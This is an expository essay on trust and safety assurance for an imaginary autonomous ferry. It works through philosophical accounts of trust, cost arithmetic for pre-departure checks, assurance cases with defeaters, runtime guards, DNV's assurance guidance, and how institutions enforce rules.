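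Checks can also come before trust. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, describe a project manager, Alyssa, whose company has carefully checked the abilities of the consultants it hires. Alyssa can still trust the consultants fully after those checks, as long as she stops checking them for the current job.

This explains how Bob can board without inspecting anything himself. Ferrario and colleagues accept the effort of checking as a reason to trust, but they warn that such reasons depend on a person's options. A family deep in debt may have good reason to trust an unknown babysitter when it can afford nobody else, although a rich family would not. Similarly, a passenger may have a reason to trust the ferry because they have no other way to get to work, regardless of how safe the ferry is.

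Moving supervision to an institution does not help Ingrid, though. A shipping authority can require a sensor reading before each departure, but she still has to take it. Nguyen describes a long chain of this kind, in which a patient relies on a doctor, who relies on a journal, whose contributors rely on statisticians and on the makers of their instruments. If everyone along the chain had an unquestioning attitude to the next person's work, nobody would check any of it. Taddeo's argument from feasibility is also weaker for a ferry than for a search engine, because a ferry leaves perhaps a hundred times a day and somebody can check it each time.

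### Checking without doubting

A person can check something without doubting it at that moment. The company decided long ago that the ferry needs a reading, so Ingrid doesn't ask herself each morning whether to take one. She takes it as a driver fastens a seat belt, without forming an opinion about the brakes.

Most of this answer comes from Nguyen, although he doesn't apply his account to safety checks. He compares trust to a resolution, which Richard Holton describes as an intention to do something and a second intention not to let the first be deflected. A resolution saves a person from deciding again every day, and it lets her and other people plan around it. Ingrid's rule does both. She doesn't have to think about whether to take the reading, so she still saves most of the mental effort that trust is supposed to save, and the harbour staff can count on the ferry slowing down in fog.

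A standing rule also makes checks less insulting. When two shop workers count the till together every evening, neither is accusing the other of theft. The count would be an accusation if the owner ordered it only after the shifts of people she suspected.

But checking the sensor serves a purpose only if Ingrid acts on the reading. She slows the ferry when the sensor shows fog, so she is trying to find out something about this particular trip, even if she does it calmly. Nguyen holds that active investigation itself shows a lack of trust, so he would probably say that she starts trusting the ferry once she has the reading.

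Part of the difficulty disappears because the sensor checks visibility, not the program. Trust in Nguyen's sense is nearly always limited to certain functions, so he trusts his doctor with medicine but not with playing jazz. Ingrid can likewise trust the program to read the water in clear weather and use the sensor to check whether the weather is clear, and therefore whether her trust applies today. But if she tests the program itself, for example by showing it a picture of a kayak before departure, she is questioning whether it will work, and on Nguyen's definition she can't trust it until she has the result.

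### Trusting more or less

Perhaps Ingrid trusts the ferry a great deal but not completely. Ferrario and colleagues model trust in layers, although the word "incrementally" in their title suggests a sliding scale like this. They define control as gathering or processing further information about how reliable a trustee is. Someone has simple trust if she is willing to rely on the trustee without control, like a tourist who finds his hotel by following a stranger's hand signals. She has reflective trust if she believes that the trustee has properties that make it reasonable to rely on it without control. Her confidence in that belief can be higher or lower, so reflective trust comes in degrees. Ferrario and colleagues call the combination of simple and reflective trust paradigmatic trust.

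They call it "deviant" reflective trust when someone believes a trustee is trustworthy but checks anyway. Their example is two co-workers from countries that were once at war. Each has concluded from experience that the other is trustworthy, but neither can overcome an instinctive suspicion. Ingrid doesn't really fit this category. If the sensor reading is worth having, she has no good reason to do without it. The ferry is then not trustworthy in their sense, at least in this respect, and Ingrid knows it. She therefore has no trust in it at all, although she knows it well, relies on it daily and would put her children on it.

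Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a quantity that measures how efficiently someone relies on a system, given the resources she uses to monitor it and her confidence that it is reliable. On this account, all reliance involves some trust. This suits Ingrid's case much better, since monitoring the system with a short reading takes very little effort compared with steering the ferry across by hand. It also fits how people talk about colleagues. A manager who used to read all of a new employee's letters and now reads only the contracts has come to trust him more.

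Ferrario's account concerns reliance that is already appropriate, and it involves optimising the effort spent on monitoring. It can therefore avoid implying that less monitoring always means more trust. If that were so, a company that wanted its staff to trust the ferry would want fewer checks and would prefer Jonas's behaviour to Ingrid's. But if the best amount of monitoring includes every check worth the time it takes, Ingrid relies on the ferry more efficiently than Jonas, who saved ninety seconds that were worth spending on monitoring. Someone applying the account then has to work out which checks are worth the time.

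### Careful reliance under another name

It may be simpler to drop the word "trust", as Taddeo and colleagues did for cybersecurity. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed for defining AI standards in cybersecurity say Oxford academics* (2019) reports that they feared standards built on implicit trust, with no monitoring, would leave people open to new kinds of attack. Ferrario suggests that reliance may eventually have to replace trust in dealings with AI.

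Nguyen gives a good example of careful reliance. He quotes a manual that warns trail runners never to trust stiles and bridges they have not tested thoroughly. Runners often have to step on them anyway, so the manual recommends slowing down and holding on to something. There is nothing puzzling about relying on a bridge attentively, as these runners do.

This seems right for the software, and little is lost. "Careful reliance on good grounds" covers everything Ingrid does and still separates her from Kari, who is careful but has no grounds. The phrase works less well for the people around the software. If passengers relied on Ingrid as she relies on the ferry, they would have to watch her take the reading. Instead, they trust her to take it because she has committed herself to it, and she trusts the technicians who calibrate the sensor. An operator who relies carefully on a machine, under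 a rule she doesn't reconsider every morning, is someone other people can trust without checking. Glomsrud and Bach use "correct trust" for both careful reliance on a machine and trust in a person, which causes much of the puzzle.

### What is a $2 check worth?

Ingrid needs a reason to keep the check when she already expects the ferry to work. In a footnote about artificial agents that trust each other, Ferrario and colleagues say a trustor should weigh the chance of success, the benefit of success, the harm of failure, and the cost of control. They don't give numbers, but a simple version of the calculation is easy to do with invented ones.

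Suppose that a check before each departure costs $2, which is about ninety seconds' work for an operator who costs the company $80 an hour. The check catches 80 percent of the faults that are present. A fault that it catches does no harm, and a fault that slips through costs $1 million. If *p* is the probability of a fault on any one trip, the check saves on average

*p* × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000 × *p*

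per trip. It pays for itself when this is more than $2:

*p* > 2 / 800,000 = 0.0000025.

If a check costs $2 per trip and has an 80 percent chance of preventing a $1 million loss when there is a fault, the checks break even at one fault in 400,000 trips. Over that many trips, the company spends $800,000 on checks and expects one fault, and an 80 percent chance of preventing the loss is worth $800,000. If a missed fault cost $10 million, the checks would break even at one fault in 4 million trips.

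The break-even rate is so low that even a very trusting person, almost certain that a check will find nothing, can have reason to check. Say Ingrid is 99 percent sure that the ferry has practically no faults, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it has one every thousand trips. Her average estimate is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one fault in 100,000 trips. At that rate the check saves $8 per trip on average, four times what it costs.

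### What 300 good trips prove

Jonas would answer that he has seen the ferry work. Suppose he has watched 300 trips without a single fault. If each trip carries the same probability *p* of a fault, and a fault on one trip makes a fault on the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^300. A common way to find the highest fault rate still compatible with the record is to ask when that chance falls to 5 percent:

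(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The 95 percent upper bound on the fault rate is therefore about 1 percent, which is 4,000 times the rate at which the check becomes worthwhile. The ferry's actual fault rate may be much lower, but 300 good trips are too few to rule out rates just below 1 percent. For small *p*, the bound after *n* faultless trips is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To lower the bound to 2.5 in a million, Jonas would need 3 / 0.0000025, or 1.2 million, faultless trips.

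| Faultless trips in a row | Time needed at 100 crossings a day | 95% upper bound on the fault rate | What the $2 check saves per trip at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 days | 1% | about $8,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 month | 0.1% | about $800 |
| 30,000 | 10 months | 0.01% | about $80 |
| 1.2 million | 33 years | 0.00025% | about $2 |

The 33-year figure is based on all of the ferry's crossings. An operator who supervised 20 crossings a day, 220 days a year, would need more than 270 years. His good experience would feel the same on a ferry where skipping the check was a serious mistake. If one trip in 10,000 has a fault, each check saves $80 on average, but the chance of 300 trips in a row without a fault is still 97 percent.

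If Jonas found 95 percent too strict and settled for 50 percent, so that a worse ferry would have had at best an even chance of such a record, he would still need about 277,000 trips, or 63 working years. A better objection is that nobody relies on personal experience alone. Ingrid's 99 percent came from logs and tests, and starting from her belief, about 1,400 faultless trips would bring the value of the check down to $2. But that result depends almost entirely on her starting belief, which leaves out every fault rate between practically zero and one in a thousand. At one in 100,000, the check would also be worth four times its price, and 1,400 faultless trips are almost no evidence for or against that rate.

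The calculation also assumes that the trips are independent and that nothing changes between them, and both assumptions make Jonas's evidence look stronger than it is. If faults occur only in fog and one trip in six is foggy, only 50 of his 300 trips could have revealed a fault, and the bound for foggy trips is about 6 percent. Equipment also wears out. Nguyen points out that a climber with an old rope has to consider what that rope has been through, however good the maker's intentions were. The same is true of a camera lens after a winter of salt spray.

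A software update is worse, because it can make the whole record irrelevant at once. Jonas's 300 trips tested a program that is no longer on board, so his count goes back to zero for everything the update may have affected. With an update every month and 100 crossings a day, each version completes about 3,000 trips. The bound then never gets below 0.1 percent, which is 400 times the break-even rate, however long the ferry sails. Some models retrain whenever new data arrive, as Ferrario and colleagues note, so there may be no fixed version to count trips for. They suggest that a program that learns can't be as trustworthy as one that doesn't, unless somebody sufficiently controls the learning.

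Users may not notice that the count has restarted. Nguyen makes this point about search engines, whose owners can change them without telling anyone. Engineers can sometimes still use part of the old record. If they show that an update only changed the colours on a passenger display, the earlier trips still count as evidence about the steering, but Jonas can't tell from his window what the update changed.

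### When to drop a check

Some checks should go. They take time, and an operator with forty of them will do the important ones less carefully.

The most obvious reason to drop a check is evidence that the fault rate is below break-even. No single operator can collect that evidence, but a company with 100 identical ferries, each making 100 crossings a day, would log 1.2 million crossings in 120 days. The ferries would have to run the same software in similar waters, and their crews would have to report every fault. A check can also lose its value because something else does the same job. If a new automatic test finds 95 percent of the faults that the manual check would have caught, the share of all faults that only the manual check catches falls from 80 percent to 4 percent, and the break-even rate rises from 2.5 to 50 in a million.

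In both cases the decision belongs to the people who keep the rule, after they have agreed on it with those who depend on it. Jonas shouldn't decide alone, because he lacks evidence and may not know who is counting on him. Suppose two operators check the ferry and each independently catches 80 percent of faults, so together they catch 96 percent. Either could correctly work out that her check adds only 16 percentage points to what her colleague catches. If both stop checking for that reason, they catch no faults at all. If they discussed it first, they could keep one check and drop the other.

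Jonas is also poorly placed to weigh the time saved against the risk. Skipping the reading saves him ninety seconds, but the passengers carry most of the risk, and he will be most tempted to skip it when the ferry is running late. An agreed change removes that temptation and leaves a record of the conditions under which the check became unnecessary. If the company dropped it for one software version, it can bring the check back with the next update. If Jonas stops on his own, everyone else keeps planning as if he were still reading the sensor.

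He may well be right that the reading is useless, because the people who do a check every day are often the first to notice that it never finds anything another safeguard would miss. In that case he should show the company his records and ask it to change the rule, but keep reading the sensor until it does. The company can also write exceptions into the rule, such as for a passenger who needs an ambulance on the far shore, so that an operator with a good reason to hurry doesn't have to invent one.

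## How does assurance give grounds for trust?

Jonas would need decades of faultless trips to learn from experience alone that his ferry rarely fails. Assurance can give people grounds for trust sooner, because it combines tests with reasons for expecting the system to work. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows how much those reasons add for airliners, whose critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours.

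Testing alone would take about 115,000 years to support that figure. Regulators can certify aircraft anyway, because engineers already have good reasons to think that the software contains no critical faults. Without such reasons, *n* faultless hours of testing give only a 50 percent chance that the next *n* hours will be faultless. If the engineers are already 95 percent confident that the software has no critical faults, the same test makes it likely that the next 10*n* hours will be faultless. Regulators also don't need confidence in a new aircraft's whole lifetime before it enters service. About 10,000 hours of testing can cover the first year, and experience from that year helps to cover the next.

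### From a test result to a reason to board

Engineers set out their reasons for trusting a system in an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and an argument that connects them. The assurance case is a broader version of the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

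Suppose kayakers cross a ferry's path 300 times during trials, and the ferry's camera program detects every kayak at least 80 metres away. That result describes past crossings, but the company wants to know whether the program will detect next month's kayaks. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) therefore use evidence in two steps. They first use it to support a claim about what was measured, then use that claim to support one about something useful. The second step is harder, because the engineers have to explain why the test kayaks resemble the ones the ferry will meet.

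The people who built the ferry are badly placed to judge that explanation, because they want it to succeed. Bob heard only their side when he asked Carol. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, accept that developers will argue for their own system, as a defence lawyer argues for a client. They recommend that the team first look for weaknesses in its own case, followed by colleagues who did not work on it and then by outsiders. They cite outside reviewers of a missile defence system, who found a risk of inadvertent launch partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

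Reviewers usually examine the case rather than repeat the developers' work, and may commission their own analyses where they are not satisfied. Even a well-reviewed case gives Bob no grounds for trust until somebody tells him about it in a form he can use, and he loses those grounds if the ferry changes and nobody notices. A passenger's justified confidence therefore depends on communication and monitoring in use, as well as on testing and review.

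### A small case for the ferry

The following case is imaginary and much smaller than a real one. Its top claim is that in daylight, with visibility of at least 300 metres, the ferry will avoid hitting at least 99 of every 100 small craft in its path. If it met five kayaks a day, one failure in 100 would still mean a collision about every 20 days. The company could therefore use the ferry only for trials with a crew member on board.

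| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The program detects at least 99 in 100 small craft from 80 metres or more | 300 detections in 300 test crossings | All the tests took place in summer |
| The ferry stops in time once it has detected a craft | 50 full-speed braking trials, all within 24 metres | The ferry was empty |
| A remote operator can take over in time when the program reports a fault | 40 drills, the slowest taking 5 seconds | The operators knew that a drill was coming |

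The second subclaim needs arithmetic as well as the trials. The ferry travels at 3 metres per second. After detecting a kayak, it takes 2 seconds to react and then slows by 0.25 metres per second every second until it stops. It covers 6 metres before braking and 18 metres while braking, which takes 14 seconds in total. A kayak paddling towards it at 2 metres per second covers 28 metres in that time, so the ferry must detect the kayak at least 52 metres away to stop before they meet. Detection at 80 metres leaves 28 metres to spare.

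The same figures determine how quickly the operator must react. An alarm could sound just as a kayak comes within 80 metres, with the gap closing by 5 metres every second. Once the operator brakes, the ferry needs 18 metres to stop and the kayak meanwhile covers 24, so braking must begin while they are at least 42 metres apart. The operator therefore has (80 − 42) / 5, or 7.6 seconds, to react.

The argument also needs a reason to believe that the three subclaims are enough to support the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a condition a side-claim, and want engineers to state it openly so that others can challenge it. In this example, the side-claim would probably fail a first review, because a ferry that has stopped still drifts with the current. If it could drift onto a kayaker, the top claim might be false even when all three subclaims are true. The engineers would have to add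 a fourth subclaim, perhaps that the ferry can hold its position.

### Reasons the argument might fail

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an assurance case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds, and the difference affects what engineers should do next. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater only gives a reason to doubt it. A report that the program missed three kayaks last week rebuts the claim about detection. If all the tests took place in summer, that undercuts the claim, because the program may work well in November but nobody has tested it then.

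Testing the ferry empty is a serious problem. Suppose that with a full load of passengers it slows by only 0.15 metres per second every second. It then needs 22 seconds and 36 metres to stop, and the kayak covers 44 metres in that time, which together use up the whole 80 metres. The operator's deadline also shrinks from 7.6 seconds to 2, which is less than even the drills allowed. The company could limit the number of passengers or lower the speed, and then repeat the trials with sandbags on board.

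Fog defeats the case in another way. It does not affect the top claim, which covers only visibility of at least 300 metres, but the case gives no grounds for trusting the ferry when fog reduces visibility below that limit. Somebody has to check whether the case covers today's trip, which is the best reason for including checks such as Ingrid's sensor reading in the definition of correct trust.

A software update weakens both the detection evidence and the evidence from Jonas's record of good trips. Engineers can't remove this doubt permanently, so they can only make a rule for updates, such as requiring each new version to pass the same trials before it carries passengers.

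*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for Bloomfield and Rushby's method, recommends that engineers record defeaters and their responses to them, as well as correct the case. A reviewer can then see which doubts the engineers considered. Some researchers also count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 5|6 means that the engineers have resolved five of six defeaters. The ferry case would score 5|6 if the engineers had dealt with the summer tests, the empty ferry, the predictable drills, the fog and the drift, but not with the next software update.

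The count does not specify how much each resolved defeater should raise confidence, and a team that made little effort, thought of only two defeaters and resolved both would score 2|2. Bloomfield and Rushby set a more demanding standard, called indefeasibility. Engineers may stop when they have considered every credible objection thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that would change the decision. Some doubts may remain, but the engineers must have identified them and judged them too minor to change the decision.

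### Three times 95 percent

Suppose the assessors are 95 percent confident in each of the three subclaims and have no doubts about the argument itself. All three must be true. If the subclaims are independent, confidence in the top claim is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857,

or about 86 percent. The assessors can also find a minimum without assuming independence. They have a 5 percent doubt about each subclaim, and at worst these doubts never overlap, so that they add up to 15 percent and leave 85. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, identify this as the Fréchet lower bound and state that it applies to correlated claims. (Barrett and colleagues write that it assumes independence, but it does not.)

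Doubts about different subclaims often overlap. If the only doubt about the stopping and operator subclaims is how the brakes perform under a full load, then both are true or both are false, and the assessors should count that 5 percent doubt once. If they also have an independent 5 percent doubt about detection, their confidence in all three subclaims is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. If a single 5 percent doubt lay behind all three, their confidence would be 95 percent.

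These figures describe confidence in the claim, not the ferry's success rate. The claim is that the ferry fails in at most one in 100 encounters, and the assessors are 86 percent sure that this is true. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and has been right in 19 out of 20 such forecasts.

Real assessors would also have doubts about the argument. Each of the three pieces of evidence needs a side-claim that it is relevant, and the three subclaims need one that they are together sufficient. Counting the evidence itself, there are seven things to doubt. If the assessors are 95 percent confident in each, their overall confidence is about 70 percent if the seven are independent, and at least 65 percent even if they are not. To reach 95 percent overall, they would have to be about 99.3 percent confident in each. Barrett and colleagues calculated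 this figure for an argument of the same shape, about whether a company could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. They doubt that anyone could be that confident about an advanced AI model, and their seven components were only a fragment of a full case.

The arithmetic also penalises thoroughness, because a team that writes down one more doubt gets a lower score than one that never thought of it. Partly for this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, though they consider them right for some steps. Subclaims can support a conclusion in different ways. For example, if engineers test the program both on the water and in a simulator, which have different weaknesses, the second result should raise confidence in detection, but multiplying the two figures would lower it. The 86 percent is best treated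 as a cautious estimate.

Some researchers would rather not use numbers, because numbers suggest a precision nobody has. Before the Challenger disaster, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold. Words can mislead just as badly. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. For the ferry, the calculation is most useful for showing where to work next. If the company learned that one untested passenger load affected two of its three subclaims, it would know to test that load first.

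### Why learned software is harder to assure

The calculation treats 95 percent confidence in the brakes the same as 95 percent confidence in the camera program, but engineers could defend the figure for the brakes much more easily. They can use the ferry's weight and the force of its motors to calculate how quickly it should stop. They can also specify when the control software must brake, and check that the code does this. The trials then confirm what the engineers already had reason to expect.

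They can't do the same for the program that detects kayaks, because nobody has written down a complete rule for which patterns of pixels are kayaks. A machine-learning program instead adjusts millions or even billions of internal numbers until it gives the right answers on its training images, and its developers hope it will also be right about similar images. Bloomfield and Rushby want near-complete understanding of every critical component and consider it infeasible for most machine learning. Without that understanding, the engineers lack the prior confidence that made each hour of aircraft testing worth ten. The 300 detections are therefore no stronger evidence than Jonas's 300 good trips, which is why the subclaim is limited to 99 in 100.

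Hidden weaknesses make the problem worse. Researchers have made programs completely misclassify images by changing them in ways that people can't see. Small stickers on a traffic sign can have the same effect. Errors can also arise when software combines data from several sensors. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown, so it never correctly predicted her path. A ferry program that kept switching its classification of an object between kayak, log and wave could fail in the same way, even if it detected the object every time.

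### Guarding the program

Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the learned program as little as possible. They contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which seeks assurance for the learned program itself, and describe a spectrum of designs between the two.

The first tool is the runtime check, in which a separate component, called a guard, monitors the system while it operates and intervenes if something is about to go wrong. If the guard is simple, conventional software, engineers can assure it by the usual methods, even if the system it monitors is hard to understand. For example, a guard can use ordinary navigation to keep an unmanned aircraft inside a permitted block of airspace. A similar guard could keep a ferry in its channel.

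Collisions are harder to guard against, because the guard needs the kayaks' positions. If it gets them from the camera program, the guard will also miss any kayak that the program misses. The company could instead add a radar guard without any learned software, which stops the ferry whenever an echo appears within 60 metres ahead. That would be enough for a lightly loaded ferry, which needs 52 metres to stop. But a plastic kayak sits low in the water and may return only a weak echo, so the engineers would have to show that the guard detects it. A more sensitive radar might also stop the ferry for gulls.

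Diversity is a second tool. The company could install two detection programs with different designs and training images, in the hope that one will detect what the other misses. If each missed one kayak in 100 and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby call this sort of multiplication naive, because some scenes are hard for both programs. If half of each program's misses were the same kayaks, seen in low evening sun, both would miss about one in 200, which is 50 times as many. No feasible amount of testing could show that the failures were independent.

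They therefore use diversity more modestly, as one layer in a defence in depth. A nuclear power station typically has a control system for normal operation, a second system that keeps it within safe limits, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a very high standard. The safety case depends on the shutdown system. The second system is there to keep shutdowns rare, because they are disruptive and expensive.

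On the ferry, the main program might recognise a floating branch and carry on towards it until the radar guard detected an unknown object and stopped the ferry abruptly. A second learned program that treated anything unidentified with caution could steer around the branch earlier. This second program wouldn't need strong assurance, because the guard could still stop the ferry if the program failed.

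A single guard may not suit the whole trip. There are always moored boats within 60 metres near the quay, so the radar guard would never let the ferry reach the landing. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. They call each set a micro-ODD, after "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A simple position check could switch the ferry from the radar guard to a short-range sensor and slow it to walking pace as it approached the quay.

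This design probably suits a slow ferry better than a car, because a ferry that stops for a gull mostly just inconveniences its passengers, while emergency braking on a motorway can cause an accident. The design is also more convincing than another few hundred test crossings. The engineers would only need to show that the guard stops the ferry for anything solid, not that the program recognises nearly every kayak.

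Other researchers want to improve the assurance argument as well as the system's design. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, ask how autonomous AI-based systems could match the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They trace the shortfall to the causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments and propose a framework of extensions to existing methods, which they expect only to "go some way" towards reducing the gaps. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, also favour assuring the whole system and not just the AI component. Researchers thus broadly agree that old methods are not enough by themselves, but they have not agreed on how far engineers can come to trust a learned component.

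### From one approval to continuous assurance

DNV published the recommended practice DNV-RP-0671 in September 2023. It describes how to learn more about an AI-enabled system, turn that knowledge into requirements for the particular case, and show throughout the system's life that it meets them. One aim is "warranted trust" in the system's capabilities. Hafver matches five difficulties with five principles, shown here with examples from the imaginary ferry.

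| Difficulty | Principle | On the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Look at the whole system | Test the program together with the brakes, the radio link and the operator |
| Frequent change | Update the assurance continuously or often | Repeat the kayak trials for each new software version |
| A wide range of concerns | Bring in several disciplines | Weigh sharper camera images against swimmers' privacy |
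| Gaps in knowledge | Work from risk and uncertainty | Record that nobody has tested detection in winter |
| Divided responsibility | Split the work into modules | Let the camera supplier and the ferry builder each assure their own part |

DNV uses "assurance contracts" to keep the modules consistent with each other. The camera supplier might promise detection at 80 metres, and the ferry company might calculate its operators' deadline from that promise. If an update reduced the distance to 70 metres, the deadline would fall from 7.6 seconds to 5.6, barely longer than the slowest drill. The supplier might think the change harmless, because a lightly loaded ferry could still stop by itself. If a contract recorded the 80 metres, the supplier would know whom to warn.

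The recommended practice does not cover the organisations involved, including their management systems and work processes. This leaves a significant gap for correct trust, because a ferry company could follow the practice in full and still need another way to show that its rosters, training and supervision keep operators like Jonas reading the sensor.

DNV's position paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, followed in March 2026. It has four foundations: engineers should model the entire system, including its people and surroundings; break its risks into manageable parts; link claims to evidence in structured arguments; and keep the assurance up to date as the system and its setting change (DNV, 2026). The last is the main difference from a traditional certificate. DNV wants to combine assurance with MLOps, the routine software teams use to deploy, monitor and update machine-learning models,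 so that the evidence changes along with the model.

For the ferry, continuous assurance would mean taking measurements to check the assumptions in the case. The company could log the software version, the visibility, the passenger load and the distance at which the program first detects each kayak. If that distance began to fall below 80 metres, the ferry would slow down or stay in port until engineers found out why.

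Such a log contains only the kayaks that the program detected, so a program that missed more and more of them could keep a perfect record. The company would need to compare the log with an independent source, such as the radar or an employee who reviews a random hour of video each day. Barrett and colleagues note more generally that developers often propose monitoring to deal with dangers they can't foresee, but that it is hard to be confident a monitor will catch something nobody has thought of.

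DNV sells assurance, and continuous assurance would give it work for as long as a system runs, but its argument about software updates is still correct. Its optimistic claim that methods for managing the risks of AI already exist and need to be combined with new ways of operating deserves more scrutiny. Its programme director, Christian Agrell, says the industry need not "start from zero". Bloomfield and Rushby would agree about the brakes and the radar guard, but they think near-complete understanding, the central requirement of the old methods, is out of reach for the camera program.

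### Can engineers build trust in?

In one slide, Hafver asks whether people would fly on "AI Airways", and answers that they might if they could trust it, and that assurance provides that trust. David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, thinks this kind of language obscures most of the work required. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) argues that no important kind of trust can be "built in" through design and testing, as a tailor might build durability into a coat.

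He starts with what makes a system trustworthy. When people use it correctly, it must dependably do its job well and avoid doing anything undesirable. The people it is meant to work with must also dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car fails this last condition, however good its software is, if it relies on a driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. The remote operator's subclaim has the same weakness, because forty drills with alert volunteers are little evidence of how someone will respond in the sixth hour of a quiet shift.

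Tate also gives an example from medicine. Some AI systems for reading medical images helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary clinical practice they raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, so the tests measured a real effect that didn't carry over to their everyday work.

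A trustworthy system doesn't automatically win the right people's trust, because they need different things. A regulator needs evidence that the ferry meets the rules, a buyer also wants to know whether it is worth the price, and an operator needs to know when to rely on it and when to intervene. Passengers may respond to things that are irrelevant to regulators. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight, and Tate thinks this may well have influenced the public. He therefore wants developers to replace talk of trust with a list of who needs to be convinced of which claim, by what evidence and to what level of confidence.

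This is partly a dispute about words. Engineers who promise to "build in trust" often mean only that they will build something trustworthy, and Tate accepts that design matters for that. But the phrase can still do harm if a company takes it to mean that its work ends with the last test. The example of the family on the aeroplane also shows that trust can rise without any new evidence about the aircraft's systems, so a company that aimed only to produce trust might find it cheaper to commission appealing photographs than to repeat the braking trials.

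The system itself can help show operators when to trust it. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurance" for any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that affects a user's trust, whether by raising or lowering it. This is much broader than DNV's sense, and would include even a soothing voice from the loudspeaker. But it also includes signals that show the conditions of an assurance case to the person who has to act on them. Ingrid's screen could show that visibility is down to 250 metres, that the case covers only visibility of 300 metres or more, and that the ferry is carrying more passengers than it did in the braking trials. She would then have a reason to trust the system less on that trip, and would know what to do about it.

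## Which rules and standards apply, and who must follow them?

A warning on Ingrid's screen would give her a reason to slow the ferry but would not require her to. Glomsrud and Bach define correct trust partly by the mechanisms people follow, including rules, norms, good practice, standards and guidance. These bind people to very different degrees. An operator can lose her licence for breaking shipping law, but may face only a colleague's disapproval for ignoring good practice.

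### Why people follow rules

Glomsrud and Bach cite the sociologist W. Richard Scott for their list. Scott holds that laws, norms and shared beliefs together keep social life orderly. He calls them the regulative, normative and cultural-cognitive pillars of institutions. In *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural Processes?*, Scott and Davis explain what gives each pillar its force.

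| Pillar | Why people comply | Typical signs | On the imaginary ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulative | Expedience | Laws, rules, sanctions | The shipping authority can withdraw an operator's licence |
| Normative | Social obligation | Certification, accreditation | Colleagues and passengers expect Ingrid to read the sensor |
| Cultural-cognitive | They take it for granted | Common beliefs, shared ways of acting | It occurs to nobody to leave without a reading |

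Rules that people follow out of expedience need enforcement. The economic historian Douglass North, whom Scott and Davis quote, points to the cost of discovering violations and the severity of the punishment. Suppose the ninety seconds Jonas saves by skipping the sensor are worth $2 to him, and the company discovers one skipped reading in 1,000. If he cared only about his own advantage, he would skip the reading unless the penalty were more than $2 / 0.001, or $2,000. If the sensor recorded every reading and a manager reviewed one skipped reading in ten, a penalty of just over $20 would be enough.

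Norms also work when nobody is looking, because people internalise them. *A scoping review of the uses and institutionalisation of knowledge* associates laws with fear and guilt, and norms with shame and honour. For example, an operator who would be ashamed to tell her passengers that she had skipped the reading doesn't need a manager to review her log.

According to Scott and Davis, shared beliefs are the deepest of the three and the hardest to change, while formal rules are more superficial and easier to redesign. This makes habit valuable to a ferry company, but habit can also work against safety. A crew may assume that someone always reads the sensor, or that the cameras capture everything. If skipping the reading has become normal, an operator who follows the local custom breaks the written rule. The definition of correct trust does not cover this conflict, because it counts both norms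 and rules as assurance mechanisms. The written rule should take precedence, since passengers and harbour staff rely on it and don't know about the custom.

The scoping review lists technical standards under the normative pillar, together with certification. A company can usually ignore a standard without breaking the law, but lawmakers can give it legal force, and a customer can write it into a contract. The consequences of ignoring a document are therefore a better guide to how binding it is than its title.

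### Who has which job

Glomsrud and Bach, researchers at DNV, group the people around an AI-enabled ferry by how an accident would affect them. First-hand stakeholders, such as passengers, remote operators, swimmers and kayakers, deal with the ferry directly. Second-hand stakeholders develop it or supply its parts. Third-hand stakeholders, including investors, insurers and regulators, invest in it and expect it to succeed.

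In *The role of stakeholders in fostering and maintaining trust*, Bach sorts people by their relation to the system's output. Primary stakeholders, such as patients and ferry passengers, bear the consequences but don't operate the system. User stakeholders, such as doctors and remote operators, work with it and make the final decisions. Non-user stakeholders, such as developers and regulators, neither bear the consequences nor work with the system.

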